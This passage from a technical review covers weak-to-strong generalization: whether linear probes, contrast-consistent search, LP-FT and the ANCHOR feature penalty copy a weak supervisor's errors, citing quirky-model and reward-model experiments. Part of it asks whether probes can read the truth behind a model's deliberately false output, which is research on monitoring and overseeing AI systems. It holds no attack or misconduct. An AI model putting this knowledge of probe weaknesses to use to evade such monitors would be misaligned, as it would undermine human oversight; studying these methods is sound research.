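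This result is sometimes taken to mean that probes find the truth behind a model's false output. They do so here because they trained on correct labels. A probe trained on Bob's labels did far worse:

| Labels used to train the probe | Training prompts | Hard test prompts | AUC against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Alice | Alice | 0.87 |
| Correct | Bob | Bob | 0.86 |
| Correct, easy questions only | Alice | Bob | 0.79 |
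| Bob's | Bob | Bob | 0.53 |

The scores of 0.86 and 0.53 come from the same layer of the same models, so the difference between them is due to the labels. Guessing would score 0.5. On the squaring dataset, the probe trained on Bob's labels scored 0.26, so it usually ranked a false statement above a true one.

One exception was the dataset of questions about capital cities, where training on Bob's labels still gave an AUC of 0.89, against a ceiling of 0.93. Mallen and colleagues say Bob's errors were hard for the models to learn on this dataset, and they compare the result to weak-to-strong generalization.

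Quirky models are an unfavourable test for freezing, because fine-tuning had already taught each model Bob's errors before probing. An ordinary pretrained student has not been trained on its weak supervisor's errors. The fine-tuning method also mattered somewhat. Excluding the largest model, the best probe recovered 76% of the easy-to-hard gap when the quirky models were trained with LoRA and 69% when all their weights were trained.

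Probes on middle layers usually continued to track the truth when the prompt changed from Alice to Bob, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Experiments that probe only the last layer may therefore be using the layer where imitation is easiest.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) finds that most disagreements between a probe and an output occur when the probe or the output is uncertain, which is another reason not to treat every disagreement as hidden knowledge. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the quirky-model finding but trains a second persona inside the model to report on its activations, instead of fitting an external probe.

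### Looking for the truth without labels

If wrong labels steer a probe towards the supervisor's answer, one alternative is to use no labels at all. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a probe whose answers are confident and logically consistent. It takes a question with "yes" added and the same question with "no" added, and gives the two versions probabilities p₁ and p₂. The loss is

[p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + min(p₁, p₂)².

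The first term is zero when the probabilities sum to 1, and the second when one of them is 0.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the question, not just the true answer, can bring this loss to zero. Let p₁ be 1 when the property holds and 0 otherwise, and let p₂ = 1 − p₁. Both terms of the loss are then zero. This applies to "the supervisor would say yes" as well as to "the answer is yes".

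They then tested film reviews on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. To each review they added a statement that a character called Alice thought it was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. CCS and two other label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. Logistic regression trained on correct labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the activations contained both pieces of information, and Alice's opinion was more prominent.

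In a subtler test, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion on the final question. It only showed her answering incorrectly whenever a text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her answer on texts about companies, although they differed from the other probes only in their random starting weights. Two simpler label-free methods mostly stayed accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. In the film-review test, the probe may detect only whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" match. A student trained on weak labels could use either feature to reproduce the supervisor's answer whenever that answer appears in the prompt. To copy a supervisor on new questions without seeing its answers, a student must predict those answers.

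The researchers expect powerful models to have features that represent what different groups of people believe, because these features help predict internet text. So a probe that ignores a small model's mistakes might still copy a human supervisor's.

### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to report error agreement for both a probe and a fully fine-tuned student trained on the same weak labels. Burns and colleagues trained both kinds of student and saved the supervisor's predictions on the test sets, but they reported error agreement only for fine-tuning. EleutherAI trained probes and LoRA students on the same labels, so its saved predictions could provide a first estimate.

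A direct test would take one strong model, one supervisor and one set of weak labels, and proceed as follows:

1. Train a probe and a fully fine-tuned student on the weak labels, and save their test answers at many stopping points and penalties.
2. Train both again on correct labels, to measure how many of the supervisor's errors each makes without being taught them.
3. Subtract this baseline from each weakly trained student's error agreement.
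4. Compare the two students at equal accuracy, as well as at the settings that held-out weak labels would select.
5. Repeat with random flips, flips on the longest questions, and the supervisor's answer written into the prompt.

The test needs many supervisor errors. With 300 errors and an error agreement near 60%, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 2,400 errors.

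Both students should end up close to their baselines when the errors are random flips, and both should copy almost all of the errors when the prompt contains the supervisor's answer. Errors on the longest questions are the most informative, because the calculation above predicts that only the fine-tuned student will learn them. If the probe copied them just as often, that would mean the pretrained features already combine length with the correct answer, and freezing them would not prevent this error.

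## Methods between freezing and full fine-tuning

Two kinds of method let a student's features change while keeping them close to their pretrained values. The first, LP-FT, trains a probe and then fine-tunes the whole network starting from that probe. It does well on shifted test inputs when the labels are correct, but Burns and colleagues got no improvement from it with a weak supervisor's labels. The second adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as the features change. One such penalty, published in 2026, improved on plain fine-tuning with weak labels by about one percentage point on average.

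### Training the probe before the network

LP-FT has two stages:

1. Freeze the pretrained network and fit a linear head to its features.
2. Unfreeze every weight and fine-tune the network, starting from the trained head.

Before 2022, some practitioners already trained a linear head first and then fine-tuned the whole network, but Kumar and colleagues proposed this as a remedy for feature distortion. Their theory traces the distortion to a poor initial head. A head that already predicts most labels well makes small errors, so the features receive small gradients.

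In the earlier two-number example, the model predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), pretraining supplies b = (1, 1), and the only training input is (1, 0) with the correct label 1. The probe raises v to 1, which fits the label exactly. The second stage then has no error to correct and leaves the weights unchanged, so the prediction on the unseen input (0, 1) stays at 1, which is correct. Plain fine-tuning ended with a prediction of 0.786 on that input.

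Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect pretrained features, LP-FT has no error on shifted inputs at any point in its fine-tuning stage, while fine-tuning from a random head always has some. The LP-FT result follows almost directly from the assumptions, because a probe on perfect features fits the correct labels and leaves no gradient for fine-tuning. The guarantee does not cover imperfect features.

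Their 2022 image experiments gave these averages, all with correct labels:

| Average accuracy (%) | Unshifted test images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

On shifted images, LP-FT matched or beat both other methods in all ten tests, allowing for sampling error. On unshifted images, its average lead over fine-tuning was 0.6 points, and that lead came from DomainNet sketches, where LP-FT was 7.1 points better. It was 4.7 points worse on satellite images and at most 0.7 points better on the other four datasets.

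LP-FT also moved the features much less than fine-tuning did. On Living-17, the features of unshifted images moved by an average distance of 0.0011 under LP-FT, compared with 0.0188 under fine-tuning. The extra stage adds little compute. On ImageNet, the researchers gave each stage of LP-FT half as many epochs as plain fine-tuning, so the total was the same.

### Why a large head keeps the features still

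Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found another reason for the small movement. They use the tangent-feature approximation described earlier, which treats the network as linear in its weights, and work out what one pass of gradient descent does to an input x:

change in features = η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) Vᵀδᵢ

change in output = η Σᵢ [P(x, xᵢ) + VΘ(x, xᵢ)Vᵀ] δᵢ

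Here η is the learning rate, V is the head's weight matrix at the start of fine-tuning, and δᵢ is the label of training example i minus the predicted probabilities. Θ(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly a step on example i changes the features of x. P is the part of the output change that comes from updating the head alone, which a probe would also produce. The rest comes from changes in the features.

The change in the features scales with the size of the head V, and the resulting change in the output scales with its square. If V were ten times as large, each step would move the features ten times as far but change the output through them a hundred times as much. The network could therefore reach the same output with a tenth of the feature movement.

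Probing makes the head large. With hard labels, cross-entropy keeps falling as a mostly correct classifier becomes more confident, and a probe can become more confident only by enlarging its head. Tomihari and Sato measured the norm of the head (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) in the language model RoBERTa-base on 13 text classification datasets. On RTE, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, probing raised the norm from 0.78 to 31.0, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.78. On CB, a similar task, probing raised it from 0.95 to 24.8.

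They then rescaled the head before fine-tuning to test whether its size matters by itself. Larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes, whether or not the head came from a probe. With heads of the same size, LP-FT still changed the features less than plain fine-tuning did. This fits the other half of the explanation, that probing also makes the errors δᵢ smaller.

Features can matter just as much when they move little. On CB, the part of the output change that comes from the features was about 20% as large as the whole change at the start of plain fine-tuning, and practically as large as the whole change at the start of LP-FT's second stage. The linear approximation for plain fine-tuning could fit the labels on 84.7% of the training examples and 79.8% of the test examples, while the one for LP-FT reached 100% and 86.3%.

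The higher training fit is an advantage when the labels are correct, but a student that fits every weak label also fits the wrong ones. Tomihari and Sato did not test this, though their measurements suggest that LP-FT could make wrong labels easier to fit even while it protects the features.

How large the head grows also depends on whether the labels are soft or hard. With a soft label of 0.8, the loss is lowest when the two class scores differ by 1.39, whereas with a hard label it keeps falling as the difference grows. Probing on soft weak labels should therefore produce a smaller head than probing on hard ones, which would protect the features less.

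A large head also makes predictions overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 64 percentage points for LP-FT and 53 for plain fine-tuning. Dividing all the scores by a constant chosen on validation data reduced the gaps to 14 and 26 points, respectively. This correction doesn't change the student's answers, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the student's confidence to find its mistakes.

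The analysis covers a single pass over the data, and only while the network stays approximately linear in its weights.

### No gain with weak labels

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tried LP-FT on their weak-to-strong tasks to avoid damaging the pretrained features, but it did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning. This is weak evidence, because they give no accuracies and describe the trial as preliminary and not fully tuned, but it is the most direct test of LP-FT with a weak supervisor. They don't explain the result, and the explanation below is inferred from the details of their set-up and from other work.

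The most likely explanation is that the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. In the 2022 experiments, LP-FT's large advantage was on images from a different distribution than the training images. Without that shift, it did little better than fine-tuning on most datasets, even with correct labels, so a similar result with weak labels is not surprising.

The starting head may also have been better than a random one. Burns and colleagues initialized it with the output weights for the tokens "0" and "1", so the student's answers reflected its preference between those tokens even before training. If that preference is informative, a probe has less to add. But this can apply only to the largest students. In a separate test, the researchers described each task in a prompt and asked models to answer 0 or 1 without fine-tuning. Most did poorly, and only the largest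 did well.

The probe also trains on the weak labels, so its head fits a mixture of truth and error. Starting from that head helps the second stage fit the same mixture, but doesn't necessarily help it learn the truth. In the two-number example, changing the label on (1, 0) to 1.2 makes the probe end at v = 1.2. The second stage again has no training error to correct, and the model also predicts 1.2 on (0, 1).

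Burns and colleagues also found no significant improvement from stronger weight decay or from dropout (switching off random units during training). Averaging the weights during training did not help, nor did LoRA at any rank they tried. Tomihari and Sato offer a possible reason for the LoRA result. They prove that, in a two-layer linear model, LoRA multiplies the part of the output change that comes from changing the features by a constant that depends on the rank, and otherwise leaves that part nearly the same. Changing the rank would then resemble changing the learning rate for the features, which affects how fast a student learns from both correct and incorrect labels. However, their probability bound gives no information for ranks below 38, so the evidence for the usual small ranks is their measurements on RoBERTa, which show the same pattern.

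### What the second stage learns

The projection formula from earlier clarifies the risk in LP-FT. The first stage learns the part of the weak labels that the frozen features can express, so the errors left for the second stage are exactly the part they cannot express. The second stage improves the student only if that part contains enough of the signal in the true labels.

Take the earlier worked example, in which the supervisor's error is 0.3b + 0.4c and the frozen features can express a and b but not c. Suppose, as a simplification, that fine-tuning adds a growing share t of the rejected part and changes nothing else. The student's mean squared error is then:

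| Share t of the rejected part learned | Truth is a | Truth is a + 0.5c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (probe only) | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 1 (full copy of the supervisor) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the truth is a, the rejected part is all error, so every step of the second stage makes the student worse. When the truth is a + 0.5c, the rejected part is 0.9c, so the second stage first recovers the missing 0.5c and then overshoots it. The best place to stop is t = 0.56.

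In general, if f is the truth and q is the rejected part, the best share is ⟨f, q⟩/‖q‖², or zero if this is negative. An experimenter could therefore decide whether to start the second stage by estimating ⟨f, q⟩ from a sample of correct labels, as described earlier.

Moving the features less does not prevent this kind of copying. When the two-number student trained on both (1, 0) and (0, 1), with labels of 1.2 and 0.8 instead of the correct value of 1, a probe removed both errors. The second stage of LP-FT, run to convergence, restores both errors, so the student ends with the supervisor's answers, as it does after plain fine-tuning from v = 0. LP-FT moves b from (1, 1) to about (1.18, 0.79), a distance of 0.28, while plain fine-tuning moves it by 0.39.

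The earlier results on human label errors fit this account, because on the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels LP-FT did much worse than the probe alone.

### Filtering the labels between the stages

One option is to remove suspicious labels before fine-tuning the whole network. TURN, a method for training on noisy labels that Ahn and colleagues published in 2023, trains a probe, filters the labels and then fine-tunes on the cleaner set.

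Whether this order helps with a weak supervisor depends on which errors the probe has already learned. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 200 of 1,000 examples, the probe disagrees with 100 of the 800 correct labels, and the filter removes every example on which the probe disagrees with the label.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 weak labels are wrong, and a filter keeps only the examples where a linear probe agrees with the weak label. If the errors are random, the probe might repeat only 20 of them. The filter then removes the other 180, along with 100 correct labels, and about 3% of the remaining 720 labels are wrong. If the errors follow a rule that the features can express, the probe might repeat 120 of them. The filter then removes only 80 errors, along with 100 correct labels, and about 15% of the remaining 820 labels are wrong. The remaining errors are also those that most clearly follow the supervisor's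 rule.

This may be why EleutherAI saw no consistent improvement from filtering weak labels with a probe. Filtering also discards correctly labeled examples that the probe misclassifies, and those are the examples from which fine-tuning could learn something the frozen features lack.

### A penalty on feature movement

LP-FT does not limit how far the features eventually move. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) limits the movement directly with a method called ANCHOR. It applies ANCHOR to reward modelling, the hardest of the three settings that Burns and colleagues tried, where plain fine-tuning usually recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap between supervisor and ceiling.

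The student gives each of two answers, A and B, a score. The probability p that A is better is the sigmoid of the difference between the scores, and q is the supervisor's probability for the same pair. ANCHOR keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained student during training and minimizes

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) + λ[D(A) + D(B)].

The first two terms are the usual cross-entropy on soft weak labels. D is the squared difference between the student's final-layer activations and those of the frozen copy, averaged over the answer tokens (not the prompt tokens) and the coordinates of each activation vector. Setting λ = 0 gives plain fine-tuning. A very large λ keeps the activations almost fixed on the training examples, so the student behaves much like a probe on those examples.

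A small calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that such a penalty shrinks every change that requires new features by the same factor, whether the change is correct or an error. With squared loss in the last two-number example, v held at 1 and the penalty λ(b₁ − 1)² + λ(b₂ − 1)² added, the prediction on (1, 0) is 1 + 0.2/(1 + λ). Setting λ = 1 therefore halves the copied error, from 0.2 to 0.1. If the right answer were 1.2, the adjustment would be correct, and the same penalty would still halve it.

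The penalty also depends on the size of the head. If v were ten times as large and the features a tenth of their size, the same change in output would need a tenth of the feature movement, and the penalty would be a hundredth as large. The ANCHOR loss has no term that limits the size of the head, so a student can partly avoid the penalty by enlarging the head.

### Reward models on unfamiliar data

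Le and colleagues used three datasets of helpfulness preferences (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three of harmlessness preferences (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained on one dataset at a time, then tested on new examples from it and on the other two in its category. This gave 12 tests on familiar data and 24 on unfamiliar data across two model families, Llama and Qwen. The supervisor had 1 billion weights in the Llama family and 1.7 billion in the Qwen family, and the student had 8 billion in both. They split each training set between supervisor and student as in the 2023 procedure. They trained all models for three epochs with rank-16 LoRA, so even the "plain" students were not strictly fully fine-tuned.

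The datasets differ in text length and in how their preferences were collected. HelpSteer3 prompts average 565 tokens and its preferred answers 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Human annotators supplied the preferences in both, using different rating schemes, while UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4-based ratings. A student can therefore do worse on a new dataset because the inputs have changed or because the raters preferred different qualities in an answer.

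These are the accuracies of the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3:

| Accuracy (%) | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Plain student | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Student with the confidence loss | 71.9 | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| Student with ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Strong model on correct HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

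On HelpSteer3 itself, the anchored student beat its supervisor by 3.57 points and the plain student by 1.71. The corresponding gains were 8.19 and 1.46 points on Anthropic Helpful, and 7.93 and 4.80 on UltraFeedback.

The difference on Anthropic Helpful is too large to be chance, since the sampling error there is about one point. The 1.9-point difference between the two students on HelpSteer3 is less certain, because there are only 915 test pairs and each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. The confidence loss gave almost the same accuracy as anchoring on Anthropic Helpful, so the large gain there is not specific to anchoring. However, the confidence loss lowered the student's accuracy on HelpSteer3. The plain student looks like the exception on Anthropic Helpful, where it did unusually badly.

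This was also a favourable setting. Le and colleagues chose λ on HelpSteer3 with its validation data, then used the same value everywhere. ANCHOR's advantage over plain training averaged 1.1 points on familiar data and 0.9 on unfamiliar data across both model families and all six datasets. Without the two unfamiliar tests in the table above, the average advantage on unfamiliar data falls to about 0.6 points.

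A more practical test used UltraFeedback, where a Llama reward model has to pick the best of four answers. When trained on HelpSteer3, the anchored student picked the best answer 48.9% of the time and the plain student 45.2%. The anchored student's advantage averaged 2.2 points across the three helpfulness training sets.

### Where anchoring failed

The anchored student did worse than the plain one in at least five of the 24 tests on unfamiliar data. For instance, with Llama models trained on Anthropic Helpful, it scored 66.3% on HelpSteer3, compared with 68.9% for the plain student.

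The clearest failure was Qwen trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, where the anchored student scored 2.6 points below its supervisor. No choice of λ or layer fixed this. The strong Qwen model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels also scored 1.0 point below the weak supervisor on this test, so wrong labels can't be the only cause.

The averages also indicate that most of the loss on unfamiliar data comes from the mismatch between datasets, and that the weak labels add comparatively little that any method could recover. Le and colleagues compared each student with a strong model trained on correct labels from the test dataset itself. Training on correct labels from a different dataset lowered accuracy by 5.2 points. Replacing those labels with weak ones lowered it by another 1.15 points for plain students and 0.23 for anchored students.

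Even the 0.23 should be interpreted cautiously, because the strong models trained on correct labels had no anchoring penalty. If anchoring helps students transfer to new data whatever their labels, it would lower this figure without reducing the copying of supervisors' mistakes. Training an anchored student on correct labels would show how much of the benefit is specific to weak supervision. The paper reports accuracies but not error agreement, so it doesn't show whether anchored students repeat fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

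Other restrictions on fine-tuning helped less than ANCHOR overall in the Llama/HelpSteer3 setting. Early stopping, a lower LoRA rank and interpolation between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights did worse than ANCHOR on all three datasets. L2-SP, which penalizes changes in the weights, beat ANCHOR on UltraFeedback, with a gain of 9.03 points over the supervisor, but gained only 4.16 points on Anthropic Helpful.

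### How much movement is best

Of the three penalties that Le and colleagues tried, the weakest gave the best results in the Llama/HelpSteer3 setting:

| λ | Gain on HelpSteer3 | Gain on Anthropic Helpful | Gain on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain student) | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| 0.0001 | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |
| 0.001 | 2.69 | 7.10 | 6.69 |
| 0.01 | 2.58 | 5.25 | 6.33 |

The best λ was the smallest one tested, so an even smaller value might do better. The penalty at λ = 0.0001 is surprisingly small. If every coordinate of the activations moved by 1 in both answers, the penalty would add 0.0002 to a loss that starts near 0.69. It can matter only if plain fine-tuning moves the activations much further than that, or if a small penalty applied at every step has enough effect over thousands of steps.

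The researchers measured the movement with two common similarity scores, centred kernel alignment (CKA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Let X and Y hold the features of the same inputs before and after training, with each feature's average subtracted. In its usual linear form,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CCA looks for weighted sums of the old features and of the new ones that correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the correlations. Both scores are 1 for identical features.

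Measures of representation drift can disagree sharply. As an invented example, take two uncorrelated features with variance 1 and change them in three ways:

| Change to the features | Average squared distance | CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate both by 90 degrees | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply one of them by 10 | 81 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Replace one of them with noise | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the replacement destroys information, yet it has the smallest distance. A new probe could recover the same information after the rotation or the stretch. Stretching a feature still matters in practice, because a probe trained with a penalty or early stopping learns high-variance directions first. CCA cannot detect this stretching. ANCHOR penalizes squared distance, so it also discourages harmless rotations.

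Both CKA and CCA showed that training changed the middle and final layers most, and that anchored students generally stayed closer to the pretrained model than plain ones. The student with λ = 0.01 stayed closer than the one with λ = 0.0001 but was less accurate on all three datasets. Some change in the features evidently helps the student learn the task, which the limited accuracy probes could reach in the 2023 language experiments also suggests.

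To check whether the preserved features were useful, Le and colleagues froze the trained Llama students and fitted new probes with correct HelpSteer3 labels. The probe on the anchored student scored 75.2% on HelpSteer3 and 60.0% on Anthropic Helpful, versus 71.1% and 55.1% for the probe on the plain student. The two probes scored within a percentage point of each other on UltraFeedback.

These probes may not have been well fitted. On HelpSteer3, the plain student's own head scored 75.7% after training on weak labels, 4.7 points higher than the new probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues found the opposite order on their language tasks, as we would expect if the probe were well fitted.

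### The missing frozen student

The ANCHOR paper does not include a probe trained on weak labels over the original pretrained model, either in its main comparison or in its appendices. The new probes described above were trained on correct labels, using students whose features had already changed during training. Interpolating the weights most of the way back to the pretrained model does not replace the missing probe, because it doesn't refit the head to the restored features.

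The results for different values of λ are only weak evidence of how a frozen student would have performed. Accuracy fell as the penalty grew, which suggests that full freezing would do worse than light anchoring. But even with the strongest penalty, the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 beat the one trained with plain fine-tuning on all three datasets, so a probe could still do better or worse than plain fine-tuning.

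Adding the probe would take little compute. Measuring error agreement for the probe and for every value of λ would also show whether copying falls steadily as the features become more rigid, or whether a light penalty removes most of it.
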